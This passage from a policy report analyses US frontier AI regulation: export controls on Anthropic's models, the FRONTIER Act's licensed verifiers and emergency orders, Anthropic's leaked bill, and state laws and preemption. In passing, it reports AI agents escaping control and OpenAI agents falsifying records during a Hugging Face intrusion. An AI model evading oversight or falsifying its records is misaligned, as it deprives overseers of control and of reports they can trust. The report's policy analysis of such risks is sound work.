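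The model's answer does cross the border, and Rozenshtein suggests that it might count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. This could apply to working attack code but not to a recipe. The letter restricted the models as a whole. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter did not identify any forbidden answers or the controlled items they would help someone build. To justify blocking every answer on this theory, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest.

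The capability most closely matches what officials feared, since a foreign hacker could benefit from Mythos without possessing it, but it is also the weakest candidate legally. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department advised companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet is not an export if the users do not receive the underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought the department lacked this power.

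The government's best answer may be distillation, in which a competitor asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. Enough access could therefore transfer some of the technology. But Harvard Law Review notes that the deemed-export rule excludes software in the form that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably does not make access to a chatbot a deemed export.

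No court has settled whether the order exceeded the department's authority. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, making that argument among others. The government lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the judge little to decide.

Even with clear authority, officials would need a policy on which capabilities to control. Hoefer contrasts restricting a model only if it gives adversaries a capability they cannot get elsewhere, which was essentially Anthropic's argument, with restricting any model that has a dangerous capability, even if other models have it too. The narrower approach avoids pointless restrictions but requires officials to know what every rival model can do. The broader one is easier to administer but could cover almost every frontier model. The narrower approach is better for a model already on sale, because withdrawing it harms existing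 customers and achieves little if attackers can switch to another.

### Is this licensing in practice?

The American arrangement has a version of the three things a licensing system needs: a standard, a gatekeeper who decides whether applicants meet it, and a penalty for those who go ahead without permission.

The standard is the hardest to find. In June an official told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration. The executive order provides for a formal threshold, but that threshold is classified, so a company cannot tell from a published rule whether its model is covered, though it can ask. Lutnick's June letter also did not tell Anthropic what it had to do to get a licence.

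It is easier to identify who makes the decisions. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The NSA's director decides which future models the framework covers.

Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they do not follow the path in the executive order. A developer that declines the review risks getting a letter like the one Anthropic received, with criminal penalties for ignoring it.

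There is also a serious case that the review does not amount to licensing. No law requires a company to submit a model, and the government says developers make their own decisions. Only Anthropic is known to have received an order restricting access to a model, and that order lasted less than three weeks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review could have gaps if major developers decline to take part, which would not be a concern under a true licensing system.

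The disagreement is partly about whether "voluntary" describes the law or a company's real choices. Anthropic faced a legal licence requirement in June. OpenAI did not, but it has foreign customers and had just seen its main competitor lose its best products in one evening. Few companies in that position would refuse a request. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system, which is a fair description for the largest developers of closed models but not yet for the rest of the industry.

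### The objections and the emergency defence

Critics object that Congress never chose this system. The 2018 export law normally requires interagency consultation and public notice before the department identifies an emerging technology to control. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process and, if not, what allowed him to bypass it (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Kessler later testified that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one for the kind of letter the department had sent.

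The order also looked like favouritism towards Anthropic's competitors because of the company's history with the administration. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the military use them for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* criticises the government for applying export controls selectively to a company it disliked.

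An official gave Axios the innocent explanation that no other model reached the level Mythos had set. The request to OpenAI two weeks later supports this, because it suggests officials were worried about powerful models in general. But OpenAI received a request while Anthropic was threatened with prosecution, and outsiders cannot tell whether the difference is due to the models or to the companies' relations with the White House.

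Secrecy makes that suspicion impossible to test. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to withhold the framework "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that officials have also told CAISI, the government's main testing centre, to pause its public reports on AI models. There are good reasons to hide the test questions, since publishing them could help hackers or let developers train a model to pass. Those reasons do not apply to the deadlines, the grounds for a restriction or how a company can challenge one.

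Anthropic had no clear way to appeal the controls, which applied "until further notice". It got them lifted by negotiating with the department that had imposed them. Even the AI Kill Switch Act would let a company go to court.

The best defence of the order is that the government had to act before it could be sure. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless describes this as stopping the possible export first and settling the technical merits later. If the bypass had been as serious as officials feared, attackers could have used it during a week of hearings. Congress had provided no emergency power designed for AI, so officials used the closest one they had. The executive order had also told agencies to act on their cyber defences within 30 days, by 2 July. The department lifted the controls two days before that deadline, which is consistent with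 its claim that it needed time but does not prove the claim.

This defence can justify the first few days much better than what came later. A government may not have time to write a detailed explanation on a Friday afternoon, but it can provide one the following week. An emergency power should also expire unless officials renew it with reasons that a judge can review. Since Anthropic favours a law that would let regulators block releases, it objects mainly to how the government used its power. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would forbid future orders of this kind.

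### Users and governments abroad

The EU claims authority over foreign developers because they sell to Europeans. The American order instead controlled foreign users through a company that American prosecutors could easily reach. A hospital in Lyon that relied on Fable lost access to it though it had broken no American or European law, and neither the hospital nor the French government had a formal role in the decision.

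The order also weakened some of the defences it was meant to protect. Allied countries lost a tool for finding flaws in their own software, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The ban made no exception for allied governments, even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release. Mythos returned on 26 June to American institutions first, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners after the controls ended.

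Some European lawmakers called the order a "kill switch" and said it showed that the EU needed its own AI. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, cited it before the G7 as a warning against relying too much on American technology, according to The State of AI's *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5*. Building a European or Canadian equivalent of Mythos would be expensive and slow. A cheaper precaution for a hospital or bank is to keep a second model ready, preferably one it can run on its own computers, even if that model is less capable.

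The August framework did not reassure these governments. The administration has not said whether a foreign government can be a "trusted partner" with early access to a model (Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026)). If none can, an American power company may get the next model of this kind weeks before the people defending Britain's electricity grid do.

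## Licensed auditors and emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

The June order against Anthropic had no expiry date, no published standard and no clear route of appeal. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House, would let the commerce secretary suspend a dangerous model, but only for a limited time and under rules that Congress sets in advance. It would also require the largest developers to hire private, government-licensed auditors, called independent verification organisations in the bill ("verifiers" below).

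Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It grew out of a much broader 269-page draft they released in June, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The details below come from the bill's text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

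A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

The model must also do one of the following: give someone help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight; do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evade the control of its developer or user.

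Falling share prices do not count as damage. An attack that cost $200 million to repair and cut a company's market value by $5 billion would be below the threshold. A thousand separate frauds of $2 million each would also be below it, unless officials could treat them as one incident.

Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) criticises the same figures in a rival draft from Anthropic, because the government could not block a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. The reply is that lawsuits and ordinary regulation still apply to smaller harms. This is a reasonable defence of a high threshold for emergency orders, but a weaker defence of one for audits, which could usefully look for smaller dangers too.

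### Three tiers of developer

The bill has three tiers, and each adds duties to those of the tier below. It counts revenue and spending over the previous three years, including those of affiliated companies.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports and 72-hour incident reports |
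| Large frontier developer | Also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | A published safety framework, a yearly audit and quarterly summaries of risk from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Assessment by a licensed verifier at least every six months |

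A company must meet both the revenue and the spending figure to enter a higher tier. Daniel King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill but considers this a loophole. A laboratory that spent $12 billion on research and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, however dangerous its models. King would apply the stricter duties to companies that meet either figure. Anthropic's June proposal did this, covering companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in research spending, according to Quartz (2026).

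A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would review all the thresholds at least every two years and could raise but not lower them. The official would have to consider algorithmic improvements, but such improvements let companies train equally dangerous models with less computation, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold. King recommends allowing changes in both directions and adding capability tests. Anthropic's June proposal started at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the bill's figure.

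### Duties in each tier

Every frontier developer would publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report would cover the model's intended uses, any restrictions on it, the results of the developer's tests for catastrophic risk, and the role of outsiders in those tests.

Developers would also have to report "critical safety incidents" to the under secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. These incidents include the theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model, regardless of how much damage results. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

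The FRONTIER Act would probably have required a report on the Hugging Face intrusion because OpenAI had lost control of its agents. Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, the FRONTIER Act has no general exception for incidents that begin in a test. The commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, argues that the intrusion would have triggered nothing under a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion, which is a good objection to using that threshold for reporting.

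Large frontier developers would also have to publish and follow a safety framework explaining how they identify dangerous capabilities, protect their model weights and decide whether to release a model or use it internally. The under secretary would set minimum requirements for these frameworks within 180 days of the bill becoming law.

An outside auditor would check each year whether the company had followed its framework. The company could pay the auditor, but the fee could not depend on the result, and neither could have a financial interest in the other. Every three months, unless they agreed on another schedule, the company would also send the under secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use.

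The penalty for breaking these rules could be up to $1 million per violation per day. State attorneys general who had signed up to receive the reports could sue to collect the penalties.

### What the verifiers would do

The yearly audit checks whether a company kept its promises, while a verifier assesses whether those promises were good enough. King compares this to the difference between checking that a student answered the essay question and judging whether the argument is sound.

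A verifier would have access to a very large developer's staff, systems and unredacted records, and its assessments would cover models the company uses only internally. It would send its reports to the under secretary and the company at the same time, so the company could not ask for changes to a finished report before officials saw it. The public would get a summary and a redacted copy.

If a report recommended corrections, the company would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do. The verifier would then have seven days to judge whether that was adequate. But the bill does not clearly require the company to make the corrections. A company could truthfully reply that it planned to do nothing, and the verifier would record this as inadequate.

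Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has promoted the verifier model, welcomed the bill but asked for more government powers to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent. Under the bill, the under secretary could partly do this by writing strict minimum requirements for safety frameworks, since companies can be fined for not following their frameworks. A failed assessment could also be strong evidence in a negligence case. It would be simpler to let the under secretary order a correction and set a deadline.

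The assessments would also be slow to start. Companies would have a year to hire a verifier after the under secretary licensed the first one with room for a client, so the duty to hire one would never begin if nobody qualified for a licence. If officials took the full 180 days to write the licensing rules and issued a licence that same day, the duty would begin about 18 months after the bill became law.

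### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The verifier would have to decide whether a company's precautions are adequate to ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill requires the verifier to consider the probability and size of each.

Suppose a model is expected to produce $50 billion in benefits, and a catastrophe would cause $10 trillion in damage. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, the expected damage is $10 billion and the model passes. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected damage is $100 billion and the model fails. Nobody can estimate such probabilities precisely, so two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

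The standard can also let developers skip safeguards that are well worth their cost. Suppose a $100 million safeguard would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. It would prevent $9 billion in expected damage, 90 times its cost, but the model meets the standard without it. A better standard would also require every precaution that costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent.

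Judging models one at a time can also overlook their combined risk. If companies released ten models, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe, each could pass, but the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 1 in 100. The people who benefit from a model may not be the ones it harms. A verifier would also struggle to put a price on human extinction.

The standard needs to weigh risks against benefits to some extent, because a rule that allowed no risk would ban every powerful model, including those that help hospitals and defend computer networks. The under secretary could make the standard stricter in practice by specifying how verifiers must handle uncertain estimates.

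### The case for private auditors

King notes that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed licensing private AI regulators in April 2023. In their proposal, called "regulatory markets", the government sets the goals and the licensed regulators compete to achieve them. King argues that verifiers could attract engineers from AI companies and safety institutes and update their tests without waiting for Congress.

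The advocacy group ARI objects in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that an independent private market for this work does not yet exist. It would have the government do the checking first and gradually hand it over to approved private firms. This would avoid relying on inexperienced verifiers, but the government has too few specialists. The June draft would have given CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, $100 million a year and a role in the system. The FRONTIER Act leaves CAISI out, although King thinks Congress should still fund it well.

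### The verifiers' incentives

Each developer would choose its own licensed verifier, so a verifier that criticised a client too harshly could lose the contract. Verifiers would have to prove their independence from the AI industry to get a licence, but their main customers would be a handful of AI companies. King thinks competition would encourage excellence because no developer wants a slow or incompetent verifier, but developers also have reason to avoid a strict one.

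A verifier might have four clients that each pay $25 million a year. If a harsh report has a 50% chance of driving away one client, the expected loss is $12.5 million in annual revenue. If a lenient report has a 5% chance of losing the verifier its licence, and with it all $100 million, the expected loss is only $5 million. The verifier would then have a financial incentive to be lenient.

Under the bill, the under secretary could change this calculation by ordering extra assessments to check earlier findings, and could presumably have a second verifier carry them out. If this raised a lenient verifier's chance of losing its licence to 20%, leniency would have an expected cost of $20 million and honesty would be more profitable. The under secretary must also revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier identified the problem and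 the developer failed to fix it.

Lawsuits would add almost no pressure on licensed verifiers to be careful. A verifier would be immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, unless its wilful misconduct caused deaths or serious physical injuries. Victims would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. If a careless verifier missed a fault and the model then disabled a city's hospitals, neither the patients' families nor the hospitals could successfully sue the verifier. They could still sue the developer, which the bill does not protect.

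Some immunity is reasonable, because no auditing firm could pay for a trillion-dollar disaster and few would accept the work if they might have to. But a cap on damages would solve this while still punishing carelessness. For instance, a law could make a negligent verifier liable for up to five years of its fees and require it to carry insurance for that amount.

Like the evaluators in Amodei's plan, the verifiers would have even better incentives if a public official chose and paid them, although they might then try to please that official. The bill requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on whether the verifiers are independent.

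### An emergency order, day by day

If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, with or without a verifier's warning.

Normally, the secretary would first have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. If there was no time for that, the secretary could act immediately but would have to explain why in writing. Suppose the secretary learned on 1 March that a model was helping criminals attack power stations:

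- Day 0 (1 March): the secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once. Congress must receive a copy within three days.
- Day 10 (11 March): the company's time to request a fast hearing runs out.
- Day 40 (10 April): the secretary must have held the hearing and made a decision, if the company made its request on the last day.
- Day 45 (15 April): the provisional order lapses unless the secretary has issued a final order, which requires a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk.
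- Day 135 (14 July): a final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the secretary has renewed it.

A provisional order lapses seven days after the hearing decision if that date falls before day 45. A company that requested a hearing on day 2 and received a decision on day 20 would be free of the order on day 27, unless a final order had replaced it. A company that expects to win therefore has a reason to request a hearing quickly.

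The secretary could renew a final order any number of times, for 90 days each, but each renewal would need a new finding based on current facts. The order would have to include the conditions for ending it and any correction that could remove the danger. The company could ask the secretary to lift the order and would receive an answer within 14 days. After a provisional order lapsed, officials could not issue another based on the same facts.

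An order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs. It would bind anyone who knew about the order and worked with the developer to evade it. This could include an American cloud company that kept running a suspended model for a Chinese developer.

Each violation of an order could cost up to $10 million per day. A person who wilfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

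### When a company could go to court

During the provisional stage, the company could challenge the facts only before the Commerce Department. The secretary would have to disclose the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. But the secretary could choose the hearing officer, so the same department would accuse the company and judge its defence.

A court could immediately hear a claim that the emergency power or the secretary's authority under the Act violates the Constitution. For example, a company might argue that the whole power is an unlawful restriction on speech. It is less clear whether a court could immediately hear a claim that officials had used a valid law to punish the company for its politics.

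The company could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, DC. The court would have to set a schedule within ten days, but the order would stay in force unless the judge suspended it. The judge could cancel the order if it was unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion, a test that is fairly easy for the government to meet.

If the secretary let a provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, no court could review whether the facts had justified it. The secretary could therefore keep a product off the market for up to 45 days on weak evidence. Even in an emergency, delaying review for six weeks is harder to defend than delaying it for a few days. A better rule would let the secretary act at once but require a judge to confirm the order within a week.

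### The only legal route

The bill would make this procedure the "exclusive means" for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If they used another law for that purpose, the restriction would be unenforceable and the developer could sue immediately.

The clause would probably stop an export order like the one in June if officials justified the order by the danger of a catastrophic cyberattack. But because the clause depends on the government's reasons, officials could try to avoid it by claiming they were keeping technology from a foreign army or responding to a danger that was serious but not yet imminent. A court would then have to decide whether imminent catastrophe was a substantial part of the real reason. Congress could make evasion harder by requiring officials to explain any restriction on a frontier model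 in writing, whatever law they used.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It uses the FRONTIER Act's figures of 50 people and $1 billion, but covers only dangers from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act would also cover other dangers, such as help with a nuclear weapon.

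Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report imminent dangers within 72 hours, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. But they would not need a licence. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) notes that they could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, warned that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Licensing does not remove that incentive, but it lets officials exclude the worst auditors.

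The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge before it could block a model. The judge would not defer to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm a block would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

In the power station example, the FRONTIER Act would let the secretary stop the model on 1 March. Under Anthropic's draft, the attacks could continue while the department prepared a detailed technical case. That could take days, although judges can act within hours in an emergency.

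Anthropic has reason to fear a hasty or hostile government after June. According to Zvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Bullock acknowledged that even someone who takes safety seriously might want to weaken the emergency power if they did not trust the president to use it responsibly. But Anthropic's draft addresses the risk of abuse by slowing every emergency order, including clearly justified ones.

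The draft is stronger in some respects. Hashim praises its rules on company security, containment failures and the risks of AI that automates AI research, while Bullock prefers its provisions on auditors' access to information.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, responded to the criticism on 18 October. He said that a court should be able to act quickly and that the bar must not be so high that nobody uses the power. The company would reconsider the thresholds, look for ways to stop developers from shopping around for lenient evaluators, and rewrite the section on overriding state law, whose wording Cimino called "not precise enough" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

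### Too weak or too strict?

Safety advocates have viewed the FRONTIER Act more favorably. Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", and Calvin thought it meaningfully better than the June draft. Since then, their main worry has been that the bill has become outdated. Zvi argues that it was a compromise for a time when few politicians cared about AI safety, and that Congress should demand more now that agents have escaped over the summer. His argument is stronger when applied to the bill's powers to order corrections, which are weak, than to its emergency power, which already covers internal use.

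Opponents of regulation argue that such laws would hurt smaller companies. David Sacks, who used to oversee AI policy at the White House, responded to Anthropic's draft by saying that a lower threshold for frontier models could affect much of Silicon Valley and harm start-ups, according to the Russian report *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026). The FRONTIER Act largely avoids this problem because its expensive duties begin at $1 billion in spending. Rep. Obernolte's office said the tiers would leave smaller innovators free to build products.

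The lowest tier could still cover some start-ups. When a company modifies an existing model, the bill counts the computation used to train the original. A firm with 20 employees that retrained a large, freely available model might therefore become a frontier developer and have to publish transparency reports. The reports would cost little compared with a full assessment, but the firm would face the same maximum penalty as Google, $1 million a day. Congress could fix this by counting only the computation the start-up itself used.

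Another objection is that the bill gives too much power to one politician. The commerce secretary would issue emergency orders, decide the first appeal and appoint the under secretary who licenses the verifiers. The time limits and written reasons make abuse harder than it was in June. An independent hearing officer would make it even harder, without slowing the first order.

### The bill's progress

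The bill, H.R. 9925, had three Republican and two Democratic sponsors in September and was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. That month, Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November and that the bill could be part of a larger AI package ready for a vote in December. No hearing appears to have taken place by early December.

If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control the committee, and Frank Pallone of New Jersey is in line to chair it (Keith (2026), in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*). A new version would also compete with an AI safety bill that Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, has been working on in the Senate with Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune. Semafor's sources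 considered the Senate bill the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027.

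## State AI laws and federal preemption in the United States

The FRONTIER Act would also limit what states may require of AI developers. Congress has not passed a law on frontier models, but California, New York and Illinois have. Since 2025, federal politicians have repeatedly tried to override state AI laws.

### How states and the federal government share power

The US Constitution lets Congress legislate only on certain subjects, including trade between states, which covers an AI model sold across the country. Each state can legislate on almost anything that affects its residents. A company in San Francisco may therefore have to obey federal law, California law and the laws of other states where it does business.

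When federal and state law conflict, federal law prevails, which lawyers call preemption. Congress can list subjects on which states may not legislate, and courts can set aside a state law that obstructs a federal one. Some federal laws only set a floor. States may, for example, require employers to pay more than the federal minimum wage. Congress can instead set a ceiling, which stops states from adding stricter rules.

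A president cannot normally preempt state law by executive order. Government lawyers can ask a court to strike down a state law that interferes too much with trade between states, but such cases are hard to win. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on pork from farms that confine breeding pigs too tightly, even though most of the farms it affected were in other states.

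### Three laws with a common core

California's S.B. 53 came first (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places most duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. The FRONTIER Act reuses much of S.B. 53, including its threshold for catastrophic risk.

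New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. The amended version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July with S.B. 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The three laws differ mainly on these points:

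| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Registration or similar filing with the state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Special protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
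| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The most important difference is the audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require one. The version of the bill in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same rules on paying the auditor as the FRONTIER Act. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

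In New York, a new office within the state's financial regulator, DIGIT, will receive the reports. Anyone can also report a suspected incident to it, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). The fines are modest for companies of this size, since $1 million is at most 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue.

California and Illinois also define reportable incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so OpenAI would probably not have had to report the Hugging Face intrusion on that ground. A developer must also report when a model deceives it to get around monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents falsified some of their records, but the company could have argued that this did not make a catastrophe more likely.

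### Plans for stricter state laws

In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed one law to certify independent verification organisations (S.B. 813) and another to create a register of AI auditors (AB 1405). California still does not require frontier developers to hire either. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September, set deadlines of 1 May 2027 for the detailed rules on verifiers and 1 December 2027 for those on auditors.

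Newsom also asked for advice on four changes: placing verifiers inside the largest developers, having those verifiers check the safety documents that companies file, requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, and requiring more losses of control to be reported. In 2024 he had vetoed a bill that would have required a kill switch. The idea had lost support by June 2026, according to a CSIS analysis, but the agents' escapes that summer revived it.

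The resulting recommendations go well beyond disclosure. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set safety standards and require independent tests from training to deployment. It could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that companies would have 48 hours to report an incident and that officials might assign auditors to them. Legislators can propose bills from 7 December, but Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to sign them.

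New York legislators have proposed their own expansion, RAISE Act 2.0. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* reports that the bill would turn the current maximum fines into daily ones, so a repeat violation lasting 30 days could cost $90 million. It would require yearly outside audits and cover any developer that has spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, regardless of revenue. The bill could also limit the computing power companies use, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

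### Attempts to override the states

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Their moratorium, part of a large budget bill, covered state laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that negotiators shortened it to five years before the Senate voted 99–1 in July to remove it from the bill. The moratorium would have suspended state rules without creating federal ones for frontier developers.

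President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. It directed federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). According to CSIS, the order also created a task force to sue states and threatened to withhold some federal funds. Hochul still signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois still passed its law the following summer. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws through a light national framework.

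The Great American AI Act, a draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June 2026, would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. States could still have regulated how companies offer and use the models. In return, developers would have had federal duties much like those in the state laws, plus audits by licensed verifiers. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* describes this as nationalising the model that the states were working out. The draft was weaker than the New York and Illinois laws in one respect, because it would have given developers 15 days to report most incidents instead of 72 hours.

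Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, has no expiry date but covers only three subjects: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage it, and incident reporting. States could not adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers on these subjects. They could still apply general laws, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own use of AI. California's AB 316, which limits the arguments AI companies can make in court, would also remain in force because it concerns none of the three subjects.

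The House bill leaves two gaps. Section 9 has no delayed start, but large developers would have up to a year to publish their federal safety frameworks, so state frameworks could lose their legal force months before federal ones replaced them. Section 9 also does not mention shutdown orders, so California could still give its officials the power to issue them. A court might decide that such a law obstructed the federal emergency procedure, but Congress would do better to settle this in the bill.

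### An audit rule and a chatbot rule

State AI rules differ in what they require. Illinois requires yearly audits of large developers. California's Adam's Law requires parental controls and suicide-prevention protocols for companion chatbots used by children, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*.

| Federal proposal | Does the audit rule survive? | Does the chatbot rule survive? |
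|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium (2025) | No | Probably not |
| Executive order (December 2025) | Yes, unless a court strikes it down | Yes, unless a court strikes it down |
| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Probably not for three years | Mostly |
| FRONTIER Act, section 9 | Probably not | Yes |

The June draft would have left some chatbot rules in doubt. Parental controls concern how a company offers its product, so they would probably have survived. New York's law on chatbots and minors, which takes effect on 1 June 2027, also restricts emotionally manipulative and sycophantic responses, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. A company might have to retrain its model to comply, and could then argue that the state was regulating development. The FRONTIER Act's exception for minors avoids this dispute.

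It is unclear whether Illinois's audit rule would survive the FRONTIER Act. Illinois could argue that the rule is not "new" because it became law before Congress acted. But the bill would stop states from enforcing such rules as well as adopting them, which suggests that its sponsors meant to include existing laws.

Trahan is rewriting the bill to preempt only state laws less stringent than the federal one, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). States could then keep stricter laws, but courts would have to decide which law is stricter. The FRONTIER Act would require broader audits of the largest companies than Illinois does. Yet a company with $600 million in yearly revenue that had spent $500 million on AI development over three years would need an audit in Illinois but not under the federal bill.

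### One national market or fifty experiments

Supporters of preemption argue that a developer builds a model once and sells it nationwide. Training a separate version for one state, such as Illinois, would be very expensive, so one state's rule on training affects customers everywhere, including people who cannot vote in that state. In his order, Trump warned of "50 discordant" state standards.

So far only three states have comprehensive laws on frontier models, and the laws are largely the same. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that together they amount to a national standard in practice. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so a large developer can hardly avoid them. It can comply in all three by writing one safety framework and reporting every incident within 72 hours. This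 is some burden, but a small one for a company with $500 million in revenue.

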